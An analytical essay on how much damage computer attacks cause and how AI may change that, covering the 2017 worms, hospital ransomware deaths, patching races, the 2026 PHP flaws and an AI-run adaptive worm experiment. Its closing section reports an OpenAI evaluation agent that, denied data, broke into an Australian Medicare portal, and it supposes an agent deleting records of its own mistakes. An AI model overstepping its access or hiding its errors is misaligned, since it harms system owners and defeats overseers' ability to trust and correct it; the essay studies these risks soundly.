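An attacker with a motive, enough skill and no fear of punishment still has to turn control of computers into harm, a step that warnings of catastrophe often treat as easy. The best evidence of how hard it is comes from WannaCry and NotPetya, two 2017 worms that Halstead and Righetti think may be the most economically damaging computer attacks ever.

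### WannaCry and NotPetya

The WannaCry worm spread across the internet without any action by users, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. It infected about 230,000 computers in roughly seven hours, and the number doubled about every 1.2 hours. The victims included England's National Health Service (NHS) and the telecoms company Telefónica, where the worm reached 90 per cent of systems. Marcus Hutchins found a nonsense web address in the worm's code and registered it for a small fee. The worm encrypted files only if no page answered at that address, so the damage slowed sharply. The extortion failed because the attackers could not match a payment to a computer and very few victims paid.

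Russia aimed the NotPetya worm at Ukraine. It got into organisations through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and then spread across their internal networks. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not recover the files. A Ukrainian official said it disabled about a tenth of the country's computers, half of them beyond repair. At one bank it infected 90 per cent of the machines.

The shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in its Ukrainian office, which was enough for the worm to get into its networks around the world. The worm nearly wiped all of Maersk's data. One crucial backup survived in Ghana because the power there happened to go out shortly before the attack.

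Both worms could have spread much further. WannaCry had its accidental off switch, and NotPetya used its stolen exploit to move within networks but not between them. Many owners had already installed Microsoft's patch, and Microsoft knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry. Some of these limits came from the attackers' mistakes or choices, and Halstead and Righetti warn that AI could remove them by catching errors in the code, helping people who want to do as much damage as possible, and finding flaws that have no patch yet.

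### What the worms cost

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. For NotPetya, they found only one academic study that explains its method. In it, Crosignani and colleagues added up the losses reported by eight companies, including Maersk, Merck and FedEx, and got $1.8 billion. They then compared those companies' customers with similar firms that had no link to a victim, and conservatively estimated that the customers lost another $7.3 billion.

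This total could be too high or too low. If a factory loses an order because its parts are stuck on a Maersk ship, a rival may get the order, and the world loses less than the factory does. But the study also leaves out governments, hospitals and every company in Ukraine, where three quarters of the infections occurred. Halstead and Righetti also made an estimate from the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that the worm cost the country 0.5 per cent of its output. Scaling that up by the number of infections and the average income in each country gave only $2.6 billion. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such figures "rather arbitrary calculations".

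The evidence on WannaCry is weaker. One study put the cost to English hospitals at £6 million, while the British government put the cost to the NHS at £92 million. If the world economy lost the same share of its income as the NHS lost of its budget, global losses would be $4.4 billion using the first figure and $68 billion using the second. Halstead and Righetti's best guess from the hospital data is about $1 billion, and they have little confidence in it.

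Money is also a poor measure of some of the harm. Incomes in Ukraine were 10 to 20 times lower than in the other affected countries, so a Ukrainian family's loss adds little to a dollar total, although it may have hurt them more.

Estimates of what worst-case versions of the worms would have cost in 2017 vary even more. If WannaCry infections had kept doubling for another 13 hours, with no off switch and no patch, the worm would have infected about 440 million computers and cost $3.9 trillion. A global NotPetya would have cost $408 billion if every country had lost the share of output that the finance minister claimed Ukraine lost. Halstead and Righetti estimate that replacing the same share of the world's computers as Ukraine lost would have cost $25 billion, although 100 million computers at their assumed price of $500 each would cost $50 billion.

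Halstead and Righetti distrust the largest figures. A worm slows down as it runs out of new machines to infect and as owners disconnect their networks. A company that has already closed because a tenth of its computers are down doesn't lose ten times as much when the rest fail. They settle on an estimate on the order of $100 billion, partly because the insurer Lloyd's modelled a similar worm and estimated losses of $85 billion to $193 billion. Lloyd's assumed that its worm would infect about 15 per cent of the computers at a typical victim, a far smaller share than NotPetya reached at the Ukrainian bank. The Lloyd's worm also needed someone to open an email, so it might spread less widely than one that spreads without any human action.

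These sums look different beside yearly world output, which is roughly $110 trillion.

| Event | Loss | Share of yearly world output |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | About $1 billion | 0.001% |
| NotPetya | About $10 billion | 0.01% |
| Worst-case version of either worm | About $100 billion | 0.1% |
| Loss of a tenth of world output | $11 trillion | 10% |

A loss of a tenth of world output would be about a thousand times the cost of NotPetya, and still at least 300 times if the NotPetya estimate is wrong by a factor of three. Disputes over the cost matter for insurers and for laws that set thresholds at $1 billion, but they have little bearing on whether a compromised computer has ever led to anything like a civilisational catastrophe.

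### Extreme losses

A few events account for most of the known damage. WannaCry and NotPetya are the only worms since 2009 that damaged data and cost at least $1 billion, and NotPetya cost about ten times as much as WannaCry. Among the other large attacks that the US cybersecurity agency reviewed in 2020, the theft from the Office of Personnel Management cost the most, at $760 million. Tom Johansmeyer, whose dataset Halstead and Righetti use, took the higher figure wherever sources disagreed, partly to show that cyber risk is smaller than many people argue, even by high estimates.

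Statisticians often describe losses of this kind with a power law. Above some minimum loss m, the chance that an event costs more than x is

P(loss > x) = (m / x)^α

The exponent α determines how quickly larger losses become rare. If α is 1, a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare. The table shows how α affects the average wait for a much more damaging worm if m is $1 billion and one worm reaches that loss every eight years, which is about the rate since 2009.

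| α | Worm costing over $100 billion | Worm costing over $11 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 years | 840 years |
| 1 | 800 years | 88,000 years |
| 2 | 80,000 years | About 1 billion years |

Two events are far too few to tell which row is right. Older worms would add data, but much of it is unreliable. Estimates of the SoBig worm's cost given at one congressional hearing in 2003 ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

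Better data would narrow the range but wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that the curve describes future losses only if they come from the same process as past ones. An analyst who fitted a curve at the end of 2016 would have found no data-damaging worm of this size since 2009. Within six months, the leak of the NSA's tools had led to two. The record since then reflects a world in which few people could write an elite exploit, and the states that could do so had reasons to hold back. If AI changes either condition, the old rate of attacks no longer applies. A curve fitted to attacks by people also provides no evidence either way about an AI system that acts on its own.

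Insurers therefore also use scenarios. In 2015, Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge imagined hackers blacking out 15 American states and Washington, D.C., with losses of up to $1 trillion, as Insurance Journal reported. According to Fortune (2015), the study gave the event a "benchmark return period" of 1 in 200, or about one such attack every two centuries. An insurer can use a scenario to work out what it would owe, but not to establish that the attack is feasible. The record of past blackouts caused by hacking is also too short to check a figure like 1 in 200.

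### Deaths

Ciaran Martin writes in the Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium* that official statistics in most developed countries attribute no deaths to computer attacks. The link between attacks and deaths is closest in hospitals, but it is hard to prove in any one case because the victims are already very ill. If a patient dies after an attack delays a scan by two hours, nobody can say whether an earlier scan would have helped.

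Researchers can still look for extra deaths across many hospitals. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, in *Hacked to Pieces?*, studied 74 ransomware attacks that affected 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. They linked the attacks to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

The researchers measured the difference between patients in hospital on the day of an attack and those discharged in the five weeks before. Patients in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker even without an attack, so the researchers subtracted the same difference at other hospitals in the same state. They left out hospitals close to the attacked hospitals, which might have taken in diverted patients.

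In the main comparison, the chance of dying in hospital rose by 0.77 percentage points from a normal rate of 3.7 per cent, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. A comparison with hospitals attacked later gave a rise of 1.23 points. The rise was larger still in the 31 attacks that forced hospitals to turn away ambulances or delay planned care, as one would expect if the attacks caused the extra deaths. The published version, by Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), gives a relative increase of 34 to 38 per cent, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

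The researchers' best-known figure, reported by SecureWorld (2024), is that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. This range matches the earlier results if about 5,450 Medicare patients were in the hospitals when the attacks began, since 0.77 per cent of 5,450 is 42 and 1.23 per cent is 67. If the researchers calculated the range this way, it reflects the choice of comparison hospitals and leaves out sampling error. Given the standard errors in the earlier version, the lower estimate is compatible with zero to about 87 deaths, and the higher one with 17 to 117.

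The true total could be higher because the figure leaves out everyone without Medicare, and criminals have attacked many more hospitals since 2021. The figure could also overstate the harm. McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days, so some of the patients may have been likely to die within weeks anyway, though the 30-day estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real increase. Neprash told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) that dying in hospital was "still a really unlikely event".

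An older Vanderbilt University study, described by Krebs on Security (2019), linked hospital data breaches to as many as 36 extra deaths a year per 10,000 heart attacks. After a breach, patients with a suspected heart attack waited 2.7 minutes longer for an electrocardiogram. This is weaker evidence about attacks, because official breach records also include lost laptops and staff who looked at the wrong files. The researchers connected the delays with hospitals' efforts to fix their security, so those efforts may have caused some of the harm.

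### Why the predicted catastrophes did not come

A few dozen deaths over six years is nothing like the "cyber Pearl Harbor" that politicians had warned of. Ciaran Martin's explanation has three parts, which he collectively calls the digital security equilibrium.

The first is that people have not left their safety entirely to computers. When Britain's air traffic control system failed by accident in August 2023, airlines cancelled huge numbers of flights, but every plane already in the air landed safely using backup communications and manual flying. Trains are likewise designed to stop when the signals fail. A hacker can therefore severely disrupt transport without causing mass casualties. Martin thinks this holds in most sectors except health care.

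He is optimistic about this part under AI because people can choose to keep it. Ten years ago, people predicted that human drivers would be off the roads by now, and he attributes the delay to the careful work of making driverless cars safe enough for the public to trust.

But his example is an accident, whereas attackers in Ukraine and the United States have deliberately disabled safeguards or hindered repairs. In Ukraine, engineers still restored the power by hand within hours. Manual control has so far worked after deliberate attacks as well as accidents, but these events were much smaller than the scenarios people worry about.

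The second part is that capable attackers are scarce, and they also tend to be calculating. Martin worries about this part most when he considers AI, partly because companies already sell tools that once belonged to leading states. His example is Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group and sold to a wide range of buyers.

He is probably right about the tools. His claim that nihilistic terrorist groups have "long craved" powerful cyber capabilities fits poorly with Denning's findings. But wider access would be dangerous even if terrorists remained uninterested, because so many other people would gain those capabilities.

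Finally, defenders can use the same tools as attackers. For example, both scan the internet for computers that lack a patch, and the outcome depends on who is better at it and whether the owners act on a warning. Martin expects this to remain true as long as governments keep their own specialists and the security industry keeps up.

The scarcity of capable human attackers doesn't protect against an AI system acting on its own. But a pilot who can land without a computer, or a valve that a worker can close by hand, limits the damage from any attacker.

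Sulmeyer (2026) adds, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, that states have long described cyber weapons as strategic but have almost always used them for tactical ends. This is because attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations and to assemble enough experts to run sophisticated attacks at scale. AI agents could supply much of the missing labour. Prediction may stay difficult for longer, because the effect of an attack on a power grid depends on details that are hard to learn from outside, such as how the operators will react.

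### From access to catastrophe

Most accounts of AI catastrophe are vague about how it would happen. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, criticizes the lack of concrete steps linking the abilities of present systems to a catastrophic threat. Chin uses "catastrophe" to mean something like several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order.

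GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* spells out the steps for an attack that does $100 billion of damage, which would require a blackout of around 100 million people for about a week. GovAI estimates that this would be roughly 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded attack on a grid. The 2015 blackout in Ukraine supports that comparison, since it affected 225,000 customers for up to six hours, or at most 1.35 million customer-hours. A week without power for 100 million people is 16.8 billion person-hours, about 12,000 times as much.

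An attacker could try to wreck equipment that is hard to replace, or to set off cascading failures and keep the power from coming back. The main obstacle to either is organisation, since the attacker would have to combine many abilities against dozens or hundreds of targets. GovAI found no single missing skill that makes either difficult.

Lloyd's imagined a blackout affecting almost the same number of people and estimated losses of up to $1 trillion, ten times as much. The difference must come mostly from how long the power stays off and what counts as a loss, so recovery time can matter as much as the number of people affected.

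A scenario that goes from a break-in to mass death or lasting collapse needs most of these further steps:

1. Many targets fail together. GovAI argues for this step in detail and concludes that it is very hard. Single targets are easier. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy*, Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for several days, but the plant was a minor one and little damage followed. As of March 2026 the United States had avoided any large-scale breach of its grid, as McDonnell (2026), in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, reported.
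2. Control of software becomes physical harm. Stuxnet is proof that this can happen, at the cost of years of work on one site. Writers who move straight from "hackers can enter the grid" to "hackers can destroy the grid" assume this step.
3. The harm outlasts repair. Dubber and Lazar's case for self-copying military agents is an argument that the intruder would survive. It doesn't follow that the damage would, because engineers can often disconnect a machine and run the equipment by hand.
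4. The attacker gains lasting control of resources. An AI system pursuing its own goals would need computers to run on, money, and people or machines to act for it. Shah and colleagues imagine such a system recruiting a criminal, which illustrates how it might begin but is no argument that it would succeed. A terrorist who only wants to destroy can skip this step.
5. Failures spread through society faster than people can adapt. Chin gives a general reason why they might, which is that small faults in complex, tightly connected systems can combine in ways nobody foresaw. The story of the adaptive virus in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* simply assumes that the spread would be this fast.

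BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse* starts from real attacks, including the ransomware that led Colonial Pipeline to shut its fuel lines and NotPetya's week-long disruption of Maersk. These are good evidence that attackers can interrupt vital services. Both companies restored service, so the examples don't support the claim that an interruption would turn into a collapse.

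These steps are not independent, so it would be a mistake to give each a low probability and multiply them together. An AI system that could coordinate attacks on hundreds of substations would probably also be good at frustrating repairs. But GovAI expects that a system able to help low-skilled people do $100 billion of damage to the grid would pose more serious risks elsewhere. GovAI considers a $10 billion attack qualitatively easier and a more useful threshold for deciding when developers should add safeguards.

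### The loss of manual fallbacks

All of this evidence comes from a time when people could still do much of the work without computers. As organisations hand more of that work to AI, staff may forget how to do it, or too few of them may remain. The same attack would then do more harm, and past attacks would be a poor guide to how much.

Attacks on hospitals give this argument some support. During a 2020 attack on Universal Health Services, an American hospital chain, a staff member said, "We are using paper for everything." Paper can replace a patient's notes but not a scanner, and hospitals' Medicare revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44 per cent in the first week of an attack. Patient numbers still returned to normal within about three weeks.

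Neighbouring hospitals may have been the most important fallback. McGlave and colleagues found that they took in nearly all the emergency patients whom the attacked hospitals could not treat, with no sign of extra deaths among the neighbours' own patients. This fallback works only while the neighbours are still running. If every hospital in a city used the same AI system to read scans and order drugs, one failure could disable them all. Shared dependence on one supplier may therefore be more dangerous than automation itself.

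Martin answers that societies can choose to keep people in control. That is true of aviation, where regulators can require it, but less convincing for industries in which thousands of companies decide separately. Each company saves money by dropping its manual procedures, and none bears the full cost if they all fail at once.

The attacked hospitals were about 4 per cent of those in the United States. If criminals attacked every hospital in the country on the same day, with the same effect on patients, the estimate of 42 to 67 deaths would grow 25-fold, to roughly 1,000 to 1,700 among Medicare patients already in hospital. The real toll would be higher, because other patients would die too and no neighbouring hospitals could take the overflow. Even ten times as many deaths would be at most about 17,000. That would be one of the worst disasters in American history, but still less than a hundredth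 of several million deaths.

The argument about fallbacks is therefore a good reason to expect each attack to do more damage, whether a person or an AI system is behind it. The largest catastrophes would require people to lose their fallbacks in power, water, food and medicine at the same time, and be unable to rebuild them for months. Nobody has measured how close any country is to that point. Operators could learn part of the answer by turning off their AI systems for a day and seeing how much of the work their staff can still do.

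## Defence: whether what attackers find can be repaired in time

Paper records and hand-operated valves limit the damage after an attack succeeds, while repair removes the flaw that let the attacker in, so the same attack won't work again. Attackers and defenders can now both use AI to find flaws, and much depends on whether defenders can fix them before attackers exploit them.

### From discovery to installation

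Repairing a flaw takes four steps. Someone finds it and reports it privately to the software's maintainers. The maintainers write and publish a fix, and then everyone who runs the software has to install it.

AI has sped up the first step most. In June 2026 OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet, a programme that pairs security engineers with the maintainers of open-source software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs and 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects in the first week, with many more findings still confidential.

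These reports go to very few people. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard on widely used open-source projects. In 94 per cent of them, fewer than ten developers were responsible for over 90 per cent of the code added in a year. Some maintainers work in their spare time, and the PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) suggests that they say so to anyone who reports a flaw and promise only dates they can meet. Maintainers also have to separate real flaws from false reports that look plausible. They and the finder usually agree to keep the flaw secret for a period, called an embargo.

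Owners have good reasons not to install a fix at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world and disrupted airlines and hospitals. The Spokesman-Review's *CrowdStrike blames global IT outage on bug in checking updates* reports an insurer's estimate that the accident would cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion. That is about half of what the NotPetya cyberattack cost.

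### The gap after publication

Attackers gain most after a fix is published but before users install it. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, explains that attackers can work out the flaw from the fix. Everyone who has not yet installed the fix is then exposed.

Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, said in an interview in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026) that it used to take a month or two for anyone to demonstrate an attack on a flaw, and another month or two for the attack to appear in criminals' ready-made kits. He now puts the delay at hours or days. In one test, Claude Mythos needed only 31 minutes. But attackers have historically exploited only 5 or 6 per cent of flaws, and Daniel saw no sign that this share was rising.

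Installation has also become faster, though by much less. Halstead and Righetti cite data from 2008 to 2014 in which half of users had installed a fix after about 100 days. In 2021, when attackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software, owners fixed 80 per cent of servers within ten days and over 92 per cent within 23. Halstead and Righetti think 90 per cent of users of popular software now install a fix within two weeks to three months, which would still leave a million machines exposed if a program ran on 10 million.

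They expect AI to help both sides find flaws, attackers write exploits and software makers write fixes, but to help much less with installing the fixes. Releasing a more capable model would therefore raise the risk of worms for the first few weeks or months. After six to twelve months, defenders might start to benefit as new software that its makers have tested with AI replaces the old.

### Ten flaws

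The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with preventing or repairing the attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens to it when both sides invest more. They modelled a program with N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

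S = A × (N − D) / N

as long as neither side has found them all. Suppose the program has ten flaws and both sides always find the same number. The last column below adds a case that the model leaves out, a machine whose owner never installs a fix. It assumes that every published fix reveals its flaw to attackers.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable against an updated machine | Usable against a machine that never updates |
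|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

When attackers and defenders both search more for flaws in machines that get updates, the attacker benefits at first, because two people who each find one or two flaws will rarely find the same ones. Further searching helps the defender, who eventually finds all the flaws. On machines that never update, the defender's discoveries only add to what attackers know. Progress on both sides can therefore make a well-run bank safer while making a neglected water company less safe.

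The result depends on several assumptions. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better than the table suggests, and Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools might have this effect. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, although AI is writing a great deal of new code. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) quotes the researcher Andrew Lohn, who expects "a larger number of more complex products to defend".

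The assumption that flaws run out may also be wrong. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a tool that only speeds up the search helps defenders because it soon finds all the flaws it can. A more creative tool that keeps finding new flaws may do more harm than good, because it gives attackers more flaws to use and defenders more to repair.

Defenders do not have to find every flaw first, though. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) considers repair after a break-in as well as the race to find flaws. Suppose defenders find flaws three times as fast as an attacker, and discoveries come at random times. The attacker then finds a given flaw first in one case out of four. If defenders take 20 days on average to repair the damage and shut the attacker out, the attacker can expect five days of access per flaw. Cutting the repair time to two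 days reduces this to half a day, which may be too little to justify the effort, even for an attacker who does not fear retaliation.

### The PHP flaws

The best test so far came in October 2026 with two flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70 per cent of websites use. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation had known of the underlying weakness since 2024 but could not find a way to exploit or fix it. At the foundation's request, the security firm Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's models on 30 July. On 11 August one of its researchers found a form of the weakness that could let an attacker take over a website without a password.

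OpenAI's own researchers found the flaw the same day, and Wiz, a security firm owned by Google, independently found another flaw. Adevărul reports that the researchers used models from both OpenAI and Google. The fix required major changes to PHP's core, and the maintainers released it on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's discovery.

The embargo failed shortly before it was due to end. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* gives a timeline based on the foundation's own review. On 20 October the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online, and the foundation brought the release forward by a day. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack, and copies spread after the firm deleted it. Another company released software containing the fix more than six hours early. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that Amazon recorded an attempt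 to use the flaws against one of its decoy systems on 17 October, so someone may have known about them before the numbers circulated.

The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and then millions, according to The Straits Times' *Cloudflare sees millions of exploit attempts after PHP disclosure*. These numbers make the danger look larger than it was. Fastly, which also protects websites, traced about 250,000 requests from tools named after the flaws to roughly 3,200 addresses. About a third of the requests carried labels describing them as defensive checks.

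The PHP Foundation had seen no successful attack by 24 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which draws on reports in WIRED and the Guardian. One reason may be that a standard memory protection made the published attacks unreliable, a security researcher told TechRadar (*AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*, 2026). Many owners also protected their websites by taking them offline. Britain took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution, and Japan's Finance Ministry suspended some of its own. This works for a website for a few days, but a hospital could not shut down its systems every week.

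The case supports Garfinkel and Dafoe's idea that AI tools lead people to the same flaws. This overlap helps defenders once a fix is released, because the fix removes a flaw that attackers would probably have found. But it makes a two-month embargo dangerous, since an attacker with a similar model could find the same flaw while the maintainers are still working on the fix.

It also suggests that the number of flaws isn't fixed. Human experts had looked at this weakness and reasonably concluded that nobody could use it, so a better model increased the number of flaws as well as the share of them that people had found. Within two days of the release, the PHP project announced a related flaw in fully updated versions. Users of PHP 8.1 and older will get no official fix. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, published on Schneier on Security, predicts that attackers will concentrate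 on such old software if defenders can find its flaws but not reliably fix them.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes a similar view of AI's effect. Its head, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents. He attributed it to "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long", as quoted in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, rather than to new attack methods created with AI. He blamed decades of "doing tech on the cheap".

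Horne is right about most of what attackers do, so existing defences still work if organisations pay for them. The PHP weakness fits his description less well. Its maintainers tolerated it because they did not know how to fix it and saw no way to attack it. More money would have helped only if it had paid for a better way to investigate the weakness.

### The cost of hurrying

In November 2026 computer failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA within about a week. Outlook and Teams were down for about a day. Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, said the failures did not come from an attack and more likely came from organisations rushing to fix flaws, according to Business Standard's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser,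 also suspected that rushed fixes caused the NSA's failure.

The organisations gave narrower explanations. The NSA referred to routine maintenance. IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* reports that the FAA had a network malfunction and JPMorgan a software bug. Microsoft had changed its network, which exposed a defect in a fix it had begun installing over the summer. These explanations don't rule out Warner's, but only Microsoft mentioned a fix, which was months old.

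Haste is still a plausible cause of such failures, because the number of fixes has grown so much. Microsoft repaired about 1,400 flaws in one monthly update, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*. Suppose each fix independently has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking something. The chance that an update breaks something is 16 per cent with 170 fixes and 75 per cent with 1,400.

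Testing would catch many of these errors, but it leaves machines exposed for longer. Daniel describes a choice between a 1 per cent risk of breaking something and the risk of an attack that could cost $50 million. An owner who knew which 5 or 6 per cent of flaws attackers would use could install the fixes for those flaws at once and test the rest, so better predictions might help defence more than finding more flaws.

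### A four-month head start

AI companies can give defenders a new model before anyone else gets it. Halstead and Righetti's survey tested a version of this policy on the assumption that AI could already help many lone hackers write elite exploits. For four months, vetted defenders would have the unrestricted model, while the public had a version with safeguards. After that, anyone could download the unrestricted model. The defenders would include Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three organisations that pay vetted hackers to find flaws.

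The median expert and the median forecaster both thought this would make a worm costing more than $10 billion less likely than if the company released the unrestricted model immediately. Participants disagreed widely about how much less likely, and some expected little effect. Many doubted that four months was enough, because defenders have so much software to protect and might find too many flaws to know which to fix first. Others argued that the eventual release would cancel the benefit, since attackers could keep using the model for years.

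The survey had too few respondents to be more than weak evidence about the size of the effect, but the PHP repair supports the doubts about whether defenders would have enough time. That repair took more than half of a four-month head start before website owners had a fix to install. The defenders named in the survey did not include the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software. Four months is also too short to replace old software with new, better-tested software, if Halstead and Righetti are right that this takes at least six. A head start would still help large companies protect their widely used programs, because they can write fixes quickly and install many of them automatically.

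### A worm that changes its method

Both 2017 worms carried a fixed set of tools, so installing Microsoft's patch closed the main route they shared. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes an experimental worm that uses an AI model to choose a different attack for each machine. The researchers published the paper but withheld the code.

The test network was a simulated company with 33 virtual machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices. The researchers had planted at least one known weakness in each, such as an outdated program or a default password. The worm used an unmodified AI model from 2025 that anyone can download and that runs on a single high-end graphics processor. The worm ran without human help for seven days, and the researchers repeated the experiment 15 times.

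In an average run, the worm identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines (70 per cent of the network) and copied itself to 20.4 (62 per cent). The paper gives the share of machines controlled as 73.8 per cent, but that seems to be the share of identified weaknesses that the worm exploited.

The worm succeeded in 44 per cent of its attempts to take over a machine, and most failures were due to faulty attack code written by the model. But it kept trying, and if attempts were independent, three would give it an 82 per cent chance of at least one success. The researchers also added three machines with flaws that became public only after the model's training. The worm read the published warnings about these flaws and succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts.

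A defence that closes one flaw at a time would do little against such a worm. If each of the 33 machines had a different weakness, a fix for one would protect only that machine, whereas the patch for the flaw that WannaCry used protected every machine it was installed on. Some of the planted weaknesses, such as default passwords, also have no software patch, so the owner has to find and correct them.

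The experiment was favourable to the worm in other ways. Every machine had a weakness, and the network was undivided. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that even basic divisions would greatly limit the worm's spread. They also gave it no means of hiding, and its activity followed patterns that ordinary monitoring could detect. It took about five days to reach half the network, whereas WannaCry spread around the world within hours. Defenders therefore have time to respond for now, though faster models will reduce that time. The study is strong evidence that a freely available model can run a worm of this kind, but much weaker evidence of how far such a worm would get in a well-defended company.

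### Harms that no update can reach

Software is unusually easy to repair because its makers can copy a fix to every machine at almost no cost. Some of the harms that people warn AI could cause have no fix that can be copied this way.

If someone releases an engineered pathogen, nobody can recall it or send an update to the people it might infect. A vaccine is the closest thing to a patch, but scientists must develop it, factories must make each dose, and health workers must give it to one person at a time. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to future work. Their argument that defence eventually wins depends on the defender being able to cover every weak point, and no health service can immunise everyone against every possible pathogen. Defence may still win in another way, but more of it has to happen before the release, for example by screening orders for genetic material.

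Copies of a model's weights cause a similar problem. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct it for every user at once, but it cannot correct or delete copies on other people's computers. Guan and colleagues' worm ran on such a copy, so no company could have stopped it by refusing requests or closing an account. Defenders can still repair the software that a copied model attacks, which should make the model less dangerous over time, but not harmless, since the worm could exploit flaws newer than its model.

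Repairing a misaligned model is difficult even when the developer controls every copy, because an AI model is, for practical purposes, a single part that nobody understands. Conventional computer security deals with systems made of many parts, each of which somebody understands, and problems usually come from unexpected interactions between them. PHP's engineers could trace the language's flaws to particular memory-handling mistakes, rewrite that code and explain why the new version was safe.

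Suppose an AI agent has learned to delete records of its own mistakes. The behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, so its developer can't find a faulty line of code to correct. The developer can train the model on examples in which it keeps the records, and then test it. If the deletions stop, the model may have lost the tendency, or it may have learned to keep records only in situations like those in the training. Tests can distinguish these possibilities only if they include a situation where the model would behave differently under each.

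A developer that can't repair a model can at least withdraw it. Anthropic suspended Fable, for example, though not because the model had misbehaved. Withdrawal works only if the developer notices the problem and controls every copy. It also doesn't undo what the model has already done, such as adding code to other companies' software.

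## When the AI system itself is the attacker

OpenAI took almost two months to notice that one of its AI agents had broken into an Australian government website in June 2026. The company had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, but nobody had told it to break into anything.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Researchers use the portal for aggregate figures, and according to Information Age's *OpenAI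 agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent also began by looking for routine statistics. When it was denied some information, it got in anyway and retrieved both public and non-public data.

The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, and obtained a list of files. It also wrote a small test file to the server and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or login details, that it had deleted anything, or that it had kept a way to regain access.

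OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past evaluation and training runs. OpenAI emailed the Australian government on 10 September, using an address where members of the public report security flaws. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the company spent the time in between "validating and investigating the facts". Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, took a day and a half to see the email and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard nine days after the email arrived, and he announced the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it happened.

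OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed other cases in 2026 of their agents getting into outside systems, as the Cyprus Mail noted.

If a foreign intelligence service had read the same files, analysts would already have had a threat model for it. That model describes an attacker who means harm, comes from outside, can be identified and fears punishment. The attacker is also breaking the law and might leave signs a watchful defender could notice. The Medicare breach fits some of this description, mostly because a company was responsible for the agent.

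### An intrusion that nobody wanted

The assumption of hostile intent fails most clearly. Albanese said the agent "didn't accept no for an answer", which describes persistence. The agent was trying to answer a question, and nothing suggests that it was trying to hurt Medicare or Australia.

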